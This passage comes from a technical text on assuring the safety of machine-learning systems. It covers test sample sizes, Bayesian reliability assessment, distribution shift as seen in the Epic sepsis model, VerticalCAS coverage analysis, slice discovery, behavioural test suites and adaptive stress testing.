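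The figures also hold only if engineers did not use the test set to choose the model. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantee unless engineers control it carefully. The best of 100 models probably scored well partly by luck. One remedy is to divide the accepted risk of 1 in 1,000 equally among the 100 models, which raises Pai's sample to about 42,400 images.

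### Why a good training score is not enough

Training also chooses a model, and from a far larger number of candidates. Learning theory can bound the gap between the error on the training data and the error on new data by the same method of dividing the risk among all $M$ models that training could have returned:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk. Take the pneumonia network with its 6,963,081 parameters. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 222,818,592 possible models, and $\ln M$ is about 154 million. Even with all 158,323 X-rays that Zech and colleagues gathered, the formula only guarantees a gap of at most 22. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the guarantee is worthless. Reducing the gap to 0.012 would take over 500 billion images.

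Such bounds are loose because they have to hold for every model the network could become, including the worst. A large network can memorise training images with randomly assigned labels, so that it makes no errors in training but does no better than guessing on new images. Other bounds depend on the particular model that training produced and can be much tighter. A separate test set avoids the problem because the size of the network does not affect the calculation.

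### Counting operations without a failure

The simplest way to test the requirement on complete taxi operations is to count how many go by without a missed sign. If the true failure rate is $p$, then $n$ independent operations all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 2 in 10,000, $n$ must be so large that a system exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

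$$(1 - 0.0002)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 14{,}978$$

Because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, engineers often use the shortcut $n \approx 3/p$, which gives 15,000. If the system fails once during the test, the required $n$ rises to about 23,700, and if it fails twice, to about 31,500.

Many adequate systems would fail a test that requires 15,000 operations without a failure. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 operations is twice as good as required, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing. Even a system ten times better than required would fail the test about a quarter of the time. Developers who plan for no failures therefore need a system much more reliable than it has to be, unless they are lucky.

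The numbers are much larger for driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years. Developers will have changed the software many times by then, and it is not obvious how many of the earlier miles would still count as evidence. This is one reason engineers also search for rare failures rather than only waiting for them to happen.

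### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure rule ignores anything known about a system before testing. A Bayesian assessment starts from a prior distribution, which gives the probability the assessor assigns to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. A complete distribution is hard to justify, because an assessor may have good reason to be 90% confident that a system meets some goal without having any view on how the remaining 10% is distributed across failure rates.

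Conservative Bayesian inference asks for no more than such partial statements. Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and Strigini, Zhao and others have developed it since. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain the basic method. The assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $g$, which is stricter than the required limit $b$. Out of all the prior distributions that agree with this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test. For a test without failures, that distribution places probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit, so that after $n$ successes

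$$\Pr(\text{rate} \le b) \ge \frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

With a limit of 2 failures in 10,000 operations and a goal ten times stricter, an assessor who starts 90% confident that the system meets the goal needs about 4,150 operations without a failure to become 95% confident that it meets the limit. An assessor who starts 50% confident needs about 16,400, and one who starts 10% confident needs about 28,600. Prior evidence can thus greatly reduce the testing needed, but the safety case then depends heavily on that evidence. For conventional software, it can come from earlier, similar systems. For a neural network, an earlier version's record is weaker evidence, since retraining by the same procedure can produce a network with different weaknesses, as D'Amour and colleagues found.

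Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, build a reliability estimate from the classifier itself. They divide the space of inputs into small cells and estimate two things for each cell $c$: the probability $\text{OP}_c$ that an input in use falls into it, and the probability $\lambda_c$ that the classifier gets an input there wrong. The probability of misclassification per input is then

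$$\text{pmi} = \sum_c \text{OP}_c\, \lambda_c$$

The method also attaches a confidence level to the result, but it is difficult to apply to images. For a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, splitting each pixel's range in half would produce so many cells that their number would have about 15,000 digits, so engineers first have to describe the images in far fewer dimensions.

Dependence between whole operations also causes problems, because failures tend to cluster while conditions stay the same. Suppose a sign detector fails in 1% of taxi operations, but in unbroken runs of about 1,000, perhaps whenever the winter sun is low. A run begins about once in 100,000 operations, so a test of 15,000 consecutive operations would have roughly an 85% chance of containing no failures, even though the failure rate is 50 times the limit.

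Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Their method lets assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation. If the assessor was not confident enough to begin with, a long record of success can eventually reduce confidence in the system. A record with some failures can also support more confidence than one with none, because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in long runs, while a record without failures leaves that possibility open.

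The test record also needs enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses two dangers. If the log recorded only that the monitor failed four times, the number of missed dangers could be anywhere from zero to four. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them conservatively.

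It can also be hard to tell which decisions were right. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been needless or prevented a crash, and engineers have to simulate what the car would have done otherwise. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculation that these judgements are correct.

Some of the evidence can come from actual use. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which developers release self-driving cars in stages. Safe operation at each stage supports a prediction of longer safe operation, and so a larger next stage. This spreads the testing over the period of use, but exposes the public to whatever risk remains at each stage.

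### When conditions in use differ from the test mix

Every count so far applies only to the mix of conditions in the test, because the error rate changes with the mix, as it did for the sign detector at the two airports. A model that gets 1% of daytime images and 10% of night-time images wrong has an error rate of 1.9% on a test set with 90% daytime images, but 4.6% in use if only 60% of the images are daytime.

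Engineers who know the operational profile can correct for this by reweighting the test data. They give each image the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

where $P$ is the distribution in the test and $Q$ the distribution in use, and then average the weighted errors. In the example, a daytime image gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and a night-time image a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, which produces the correct 4.6%.

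The correction makes the result less precise because it gives more weight to the part of the test with the least data. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test images show night scenes and the model gets 10 of those wrong. The exact 95% interval for the night-time error rate runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. Even if the daytime rate were known perfectly, the error rate in use could be from 2.6% to 7.6%.

If the test contains no night-time images, $P(x)$ is zero for them and the weight is undefined. The model could then be right about every night-time image or wrong about every one, so the data show only that the error rate in use lies between 0.6% and 40.6%.

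Reweighting also assumes that the relation between the inputs and the correct answers stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as a common assumption of methods that estimate performance without new labels. The assumption fails, for instance, if two hospitals would give the same X-ray different diagnoses. When engineers weight broad slices such as day and night, they also assume that each slice looks the same in both places.

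Hospitals often cannot share patient records for privacy reasons. *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) describes an algorithm that needs only summary statistics from the new site, such as the share of patients with each condition. The algorithm weights the patients at the original hospital until their statistics match those of the new site. Usually infinitely many sets of weights would achieve this, so it looks for the set closest to equal weights. Even when the share of patients with each condition matches, the two groups can still differ in ways the statistics don't capture, such as how often conditions occur together.

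The labels may come from an unrepresentative group. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies intensive-care patients whose outcome is a laboratory result. That result exists only if a doctor ordered the test within 12 or 24 hours of admission, and doctors presumably order more tests for patients they are worried about. An estimate for another hospital therefore has to correct for both the different patients and the missing results.

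### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' sepsis model is the best-known case of a model that did worse in use than its developer reported. The medical-records company released it in 2018 to score hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites.

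Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The model identified 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

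Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes, whereas the researchers used a clinical definition. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reported that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were imprecise and not meaningful to patients. Both figures could therefore be correct, although only the one based on the clinical definition measured what hospitals needed.

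Later studies at other hospitals gave similar results. The meta-analysis pooled three of them and found an AUC of 0.65. The AUC varied between hospitals far more than chance would produce. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

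Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it during 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had adjusted the model beforehand. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The original version's AUC on the same visits was between 0.65 and 0.84. The researchers suggest that one weakness of the original was its use of antibiotics as an input, since doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection.

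To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged visits that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
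| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The thresholds vary so much that a hospital cannot safely use another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. The last column also shows the effect of the operational profile. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients have sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth and a larger share of its patients can therefore trigger a false alarm.

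The results also depend on which scores and patients are counted. The AUC at Emory was 0.90 when each visit counted once, but 0.76 when each of the model's 15-minute scores counted separately. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. In Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining cases amounts to catching about 42% of all cases, so a hospital that requires a 60% detection rate has to specify which patients the rate covers.

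According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise each hospital to validate the model on its own patients.

### Estimating accuracy at a new site without labels

Validating a model locally requires labels from experts, whose time is expensive. Several methods therefore estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated, meaning that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the methods add a correction. Average thresholded confidence, for example, starts with labelled images from the original site. If the model is right on 90% of those images, engineers find the confidence level that 90% of them exceed. If 82% of the images at the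 new site exceed the same level, they estimate the accuracy there at 82%.

In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested methods for estimating a model's performance without labels. They trained networks on each of three public collections of chest X-rays to detect three medical conditions, then estimated each network's accuracy on all three collections. The estimates were wrong by an average of 0.7 percentage points on new images from the collection used for training, and by about 5 points on the other two collections.

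They then simulated two kinds of change. In the first, they added white bars to the X-rays, mostly to those of patients with fluid around the lungs, so that the network could learn the bars as a shortcut. When the bars no longer matched the disease, the estimated performance fell, but by less than the real performance. In the second, they varied the share of patients with the disease, which was originally 38%, between 5% and 95%, and every method failed on at least some measures. This is a serious limitation, since the share of visits with sepsis differed more than threefold between the hospitals in the Epic study.

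*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) improves on these methods by correcting the model's confidence separately for each possible answer and by averaging several measures of confidence. On three classification tasks, one of which used images of skin lesions from seven other institutions, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Other measures remain much harder to estimate. The average error was 15.8 points for sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model finds, and 24.1 points for precision, the share of positive answers that are right. An average error of about 16 points makes the estimate of little use to a hospital that requires a sensitivity of 60%.

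Another approach keeps the labelled images and changes their appearance. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulates how the same X-rays would look if they came from a different scanner or group of patients, and measures the model's performance on the altered images. The predicted changes in performance correlated with the real ones at 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best earlier method. The rank correlation was only 0.49, so the simulation seems better at separating large drops from small ones than at ordering similar drops. Differences between patient groups had smaller effects than those between scanners and were harder to predict. The method also requires engineers to know in advance what will be different at the new site.

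*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) points out in its review of the field that every method must make some assumptions. If a model flags few cases of edema at a new hospital, edema may be rare there or the model may be missing it. The images and the model's answers could be identical in both situations, so only labels can distinguish them. Li and colleagues say nobody should expect a guarantee for arbitrary changes, and recommend checking a small labelled sample when the change could be severe.

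Such a sample can be very small and still estimate accuracy about as well as the label-free methods. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the estimate from a random sample of 23 labelled images is off by about 5 percentage points on average, and the estimate from 60 images by about 3. Measuring sensitivity takes more work, because only patients with the disease count towards it. At a hospital like MetroHealth, where 1.8% of visits involve sepsis, doctors would have to review more than 5,000 randomly chosen visits to find a hundred cases.

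## Covering the conditions with tests and finding where the model fails

An error rate is an average, so a model can meet its requirement and still fail almost every time in some rare condition. Engineers therefore also need to know whether the test data covered every part of the ODD and where in the ODD the errors occur.

### What engineers require of the data

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) includes a list of properties that data should have. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car in the UK.

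- **Relevance** means that the data match the place and equipment of use. If the images come from Germany, developers have to remove the signs that don't exist on UK roads.
- **Accuracy** mostly concerns labels. The box that a labeller draws around a stop sign has to contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it.
- **Balance** means that there are enough examples of each class. In the example, some wildlife warning signs are too rare, so the developers merge them into one class.
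- **Completeness** means that the data include every viable combination of conditions such as rain, fog and glare. The example has too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

EASA requires test data to be both complete and representative. Its *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a two-year research project, defines a complete dataset as one that sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and a representative dataset as one whose key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the real inputs. The project tried many ways to measure the two properties and found that no method or tool was enough by itself and that all of them needed expert analysis.

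### Why representative data leave gaps

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) point out that people use "representative" both for a sample that covers the input space and for one that mimics the population. The second kind contains few rare cases by design. Suppose the sun stands directly behind a No Entry sign in 1 of 10,000 images. Pai's sample of 26,393 images would contain two or three such images on average and would have a 7% chance of containing none. A model that misclassified them all would lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

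Data that cover everything equally have the opposite problem. One way to measure it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the intended distribution $P$ with the distribution $Q$ in the data:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the conditions in use and those in the test set is zero when the two distributions are identical. If 90% of images in use are taken in daytime but the test set is half day and half night, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a scale in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* on which this value is "poor" and anything from 0.5 upwards is a fail. The scale is their own engineering guidance, since EASA sets no thresholds.

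They applied it to 1.97 million rows of simulated data from VerticalCAS, an experimental neural-network system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The data filled 89.65% of the bins, or small intervals, into which the researchers divided the range of altitude differences between the two aircraft, but their divergence from the intended distribution was 1.04. The data were concentrated within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, whereas the intended distribution was much broader.

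The researchers present this as proof that coverage and representativeness are distinct. They are distinct, but this example does not show it clearly. The intended distribution was an assumption, and the researchers accept that real encounters may well cluster at small altitude differences. The formula is also undefined for an empty bin, so they gave each empty bin a probability of one in a million. An empty bin that should hold 1% of the data then adds about 0.09 to the divergence, and six such bins are enough for a fail. Some of the failure may therefore come from missing data rather than wrong proportions. The same altitude data scored "good" on a second measure that is less sensitive to empty bins.

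The chi-squared test, which EASA lists as an option, was not useful because with so many rows it detects deviations too small to matter. It rejected even the data on time to closest approach, which matched their intended distribution almost perfectly.

Stefani and colleagues want one dataset to meet both demands, and they check representativeness first. But if engineers then add a scenario for every missing combination, they change the proportions again. It seems simpler to keep two test sets, a representative one for measuring the error rate and another for finding failures. AMLAS already recommends something similar for its verification data, which the development team doesn't see. This data need not be balanced or complete, and should over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The share of errors on such a set is a poor guide to the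 error rate in use unless engineers can weight the cases to match the operational profile.

### Measuring coverage on VerticalCAS

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, addresses the other half of EASA's demand. It counts a dataset as complete only if every relevant combination of bins contains at least one data point. Because these combinations multiply exponentially as parameters are added, most of the method consists of ways to reduce the number of combinations.

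First, engineers group related parameters. For example, they could combine the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter, provided that this hides no difference that matters for safety. VerticalCAS has only five inputs, so the researchers skipped this step.

Next, engineers look for dependencies between conditions. Some follow exactly from physics, and engineers can use them to remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot lead to harm. Others are statistical, such as a link between season and temperature. A statistical model can show that a combination is unlikely, but engineers still have to test it unless the certifying authority agrees to drop it.

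Engineers then divide each remaining parameter into bins, with finer bins where small differences affect safety more, though the researchers used bins of equal size for simplicity. The altitude difference, from −1,500 to 1,500 feet, has 100 bins of 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. Each aircraft's vertical speed has 32 bins, the time to closest approach has 60 bins of one second, and the system's previous advice has nine possible values. This gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

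The table shows how the researchers reduced this number. The two intermediate figures are calculated from their bins and rules.

| Step | Combinations left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All five inputs | 55,296,000 | Choice of bin sizes |
| Treat all previous advice as one bin | 6,144,000 | Choice of scope |
| Keep the other aircraft in level flight | 192,000 | Choice of scope |
| Remove altitude differences too large to close in time | about 153,000 | Physics |
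| Remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart | 76,416 | Physics and a judgement about risk |

The cut based on physics works as follows. VerticalCAS is meant to prevent the aircraft from coming within 100 feet of each other vertically. If the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, then with $\tau$ seconds left a conflict is possible only from an altitude difference of at most

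$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\; 100 + \tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right) \text{ feet}$$

With 10 seconds left, this is 633 feet. The whole range is relevant when about 26 seconds or more are left. The rule removes about a fifth of the combinations, and the argument for it is sound as long as the other aircraft stays level. If that aircraft could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet a minute, the whole range would be relevant at 13 seconds or more, and the rule would remove only about a tenth.

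The last cut is harder to accept. It removes half of the remaining combinations because the aircraft are moving apart and the researchers regard these encounters as non-critical. Suppose an aircraft is 200 feet below the other and descending, with 40 seconds left. If the network wrongly advised a climb of 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft would reach the other's altitude about 8 seconds after it began to climb at that rate. Tests are supposed to find this kind of mistake. This cut is safe only if the aircraft keeps descending, whereas the previous one allows it to change its vertical speed at will.

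Narrowing the scope makes by far the largest cuts, reducing the number of combinations by a factor of 288. The researchers treat previous advice as one bin because it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. However, the system takes previous advice as an input to stop its advice from switching back and forth, so a right answer for one value of previous advice doesn't guarantee a right answer for the other eight. A claim of full coverage would therefore apply only to encounters with an aircraft in level flight and whatever previous advice happened to be in the data.

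The 1.97 million rows covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%, with an average of about 300 rows for each combination covered. After the last two cuts, they covered 2,001 of 76,416, or 2.62%. Coverage fell because the rules removed more than two thirds of the covered combinations. The low figures are no surprise, since nobody had designed the simulations to achieve coverage, but they show that a dataset can have many rows and still cover few combinations.

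The most useful output is probably the list of 74,415 missing combinations. Engineers can convert each one back into an altitude difference, a vertical speed and a time, simulate that encounter, and repeat the count until the list is empty.

### Covering pairs instead of every combination

With more parameters, even a reduced list becomes too long. Combinatorial testing, or t-way testing, needs fewer tests because it only requires that, for every choice of $t$ parameters, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. In its concept paper, EASA expects developers to evaluate the model's performance with coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters, which is the case $t = 2$.

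For example, Paterson and colleagues list six conditions for the stop-sign detector. Rain, fog and the angle of glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to it have three each.

| What the tests must include | Fewest tests needed |
|---|---|
| Every combination of all six conditions | 1,728 |
| Every combination of any three conditions | 64 |
| Every combination of any two conditions | between 16 and 25 |

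There are 183 pairs of values to cover. Each image shows one level of each of the six conditions, so it covers 15 pairs. Rain and fog alone have 16 pairs, so the tests need at least 16 images. A standard design covers all 183 pairs with 25 images.

The argument for testing combinations of only two or three parameters comes from ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, between 70% and 97% of failures required particular values of at most two parameters, and none required more than six.

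It is not clear that this carries over to neural networks. A programmer's mistake often sits in a branch of the code that runs only under one or two conditions, whereas every input to a network passes through the same calculation. Fog, poor light and a half-hidden sign may be harmless alone or in pairs, yet together leave too little of the sign to recognise. These three conditions have 36 combinations, so a suite of 25 images leaves out at least 11. In collision avoidance, the danger depends on three parameters. For example, an altitude difference of 600 feet with 15 seconds left is dangerous at some vertical speeds and not at others. 6,000 tests can cover every pair of values of the three VerticalCAS parameters, but they would leave 97% of the 192,000 combinations untested.

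### What one point in a bin shows

A bin counts as covered as soon as one test point falls into it, even if the aircraft then collide. An empty bin means there is no test evidence for the conditions it represents. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

Passing one test is weak evidence about the rest of the bin. If a model fails on 20% of the inputs in a bin, a single random test has an 80% chance of passing, and it takes 14 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the model fails on 1% of the inputs, it takes 299 tests per bin, or about 23 million across all 76,416 combinations. With a network as small as those in VerticalCAS, engineers can sometimes replace the tests in a bin with a proof that covers every point in it. Passing a test is even weaker evidence when the inputs are images, because the ODD's parameters leave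 so much of the picture unspecified.

Two inputs in the same bin may also lead to very different activity inside the network. Researchers have tried to measure coverage there instead. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, modelled on the practice of counting how many lines of a program the tests run. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input:

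$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{number of neurons activated by at least one test}}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

Measuring how many lines of code a test runs is useless for a neural network, because almost any input runs all of them. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, ten random test inputs ran 100% of the code but never activated more than 34% of the neurons. *DeepXplore* then searched for inputs that both activated new neurons and made several networks for the same task disagree, and it found thousands of errors.

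Later work suggests that the coverage part contributed little to this success. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that the errors came from deliberately searching for inputs that fool the network. They found such inputs throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide up, so reaching new parts of that space did not explain the errors. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of coverage directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by adding a reward for neuron coverage to standard algorithms that generate misleading inputs. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a test suite biased towards particular answers.

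This is a good reason not to use neuron coverage as evidence of adequacy. A line of code that no test has run could contain a programmer's mistake, whereas an inactive neuron corresponds to no particular requirement or condition. The easiest way to activate it may be with an image that no camera would ever take.

### Measuring performance on slices

If coverage can't find the failures, engineers have to look for them. The simplest way is to choose slices of the test data in advance and tabulate the error rate for each one. This requires test data labelled with the property that defines the slices as well as the correct answer.

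In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tested the suspected shortcut in detecting collapsed lungs by comparing patients with and without a chest drain, which treats the condition. Their network had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. It therefore did worse on untreated patients, for whom it would be most useful.

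Someone first had to think of chest drains and label them. Small slices also produce false alarms. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% everywhere, and engineers check 100 slices of 50 images each. On average, two or three of those slices will show an error rate of at least 20% by chance. Engineers therefore need to confirm a weak slice on new data before they act on it.

Automatic slice discovery removes the need to name the property in advance. The best-known method is *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). It takes the model's predictions on a set of labelled images and a second network trained on pictures and their captions, which converts each image into a list of numbers $z$ such that images with similar content get similar numbers. *Domino* then sorts the images into groups. How well an image with correct label $y$ and predicted label $\hat{y}$ fits into group $j$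 depends on the product

$$P(z \mid j)\; P(y \mid j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y} \mid j)^{\gamma}$$

The first factor favours groups of images that look alike, and the other two favour groups in which the model makes the same kind of mistake. The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. If it is zero, the method ignores the mistakes, and if it is very large, the method groups mistakes that have nothing visible in common. Because the second network handles text as well as images, *Domino* can also search for a phrase that describes each group.

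The researchers tested this method on 1,235 cases they had prepared with a known weak slice. *Domino* identified the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed nearly two thirds, finding no weak slice is poor evidence that there is none. The method also depends on what the second network represents. If that network produces nearly the same numbers for X-rays with and without a metal token, no grouping will separate them.

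More recent methods use language models to suggest what a group of errors has in common. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2025) retrieves sentences, for instance from radiology reports, that fit the images a model gets right better than those it gets wrong. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as that the classifier relies on chest drains, and the method tests each one by comparing accuracy on images with and without that feature. On six datasets of natural and medical images, it found weak slices more reliably than earlier methods. However, it can miss features that the text leaves out. Radiologists describe the patient, for example, and few would mention that an image file has inverted colours.

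People also have to interpret the output correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 participants 40 slices from two discovery methods and asked them to form hypotheses about where an object detector did badly. The methods helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but participants still struggled to work out what the images in a slice had in common. A slice therefore gives engineers a hypothesis, which they can test by collecting more images of the suspected kind.

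### Behavioural test suites

Slice methods can only sort data that already exist. For language models, it is easy to write new inputs, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a systematic procedure called CheckList. Testers list the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, and write templates with blanks that a program fills in hundreds of ways. They then apply three kinds of test, shown here with the failure rates of one commercial model that rates the sentiment of a text:

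| Kind of test | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer is known | A negated compliment, such as "I can't say I recommend the food", must count as negative | 76.4% |
| The answer must not change | Replacing Chicago with Dallas must not affect the sentiment | 20.8% |
| The answer may change in only one direction | Adding an insult must not make the text more positive | 34.6% |

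The second and third kinds don't require a known correct answer, so testers can apply them to large amounts of unlabelled text. In a separate experiment, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many bugs.

The failure rates are shares of generated sentences, most of which a customer may never write, so 76.4% doesn't mean that the model misreads three quarters of real reviews with a negation. The suite also contains only cases the testers thought of. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, had a language model propose further tests similar to those that had already exposed failures, while people decided which ones were valid. Users found five to ten times as many bugs this way as with earlier approaches.

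The same idea now works for images. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) uses simulated X-rays that keep the disease but change the scanner, so the classifier's answer must not change. This test is only as good as the image generator. If the generator accidentally removes a faint sign of disease along with the old scanner's characteristics, a classifier that correctly changes its answer will seem to have failed.

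### Searching for failures in simulation

Collision avoidance and driving unfold over time, and a failure may require an unlucky sequence of events. Random simulation rarely produces one. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), searches for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. It needs a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability for each disturbance, such as a sensor error or a sudden turn by the other aircraft. The search algorithm chooses the disturbances $x_1, \dots, x_T$ to

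$$\text{maximise} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance at step $t$. Without this term, the search would return absurd cases in which a pilot dives straight at the other aircraft. In practice, the algorithm is a form of reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error. It loses points for improbable disturbances and, if a run ends safely, for how far the aircraft remained apart. It can therefore learn from near misses before it has found a single collision.

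Lee and colleagues used the method to find dangerous encounters for a prototype of ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a car approaching pedestrians at a crossing. A version that used a neural network to guide the search found failures that were more likely to occur, and needed fewer simulations than the original algorithm. The method produces examples of failures but not a failure rate. If it finds none, there may still be failures in cases it didn't search.

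Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001 for structures such as buildings, does estimate a rate. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Engineers could run 1,000 random encounters and keep the 100 in which the aircraft came closest. They then generate new encounters by slightly changing these 100, keeping only changes that leave the aircraft at least as close, until they again have 1,000, and repeat. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are the increasingly close approaches and $F_m$ is the collision, then

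$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\, P(F_2 \mid F_1) \cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

Estimating a collision probability of one in a million takes six stages and about 5,500 simulations if the probability at each stage is 0.1. Random sampling would take ten million simulations to produce ten collisions. Höhndorf and colleagues (2024), whose work Stefani and colleagues describe, combine the staged method with a statistical model of how the ODD's parameters depend on one another, so that the search concentrates on realistic combinations.

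The method relies on failures being preceded by near misses. If a network gives good advice in almost every encounter but the opposite advice in one small region, the distance between the aircraft may not shrink as the search approaches that region. The estimate can then be far too low, and nothing in the result will show it.

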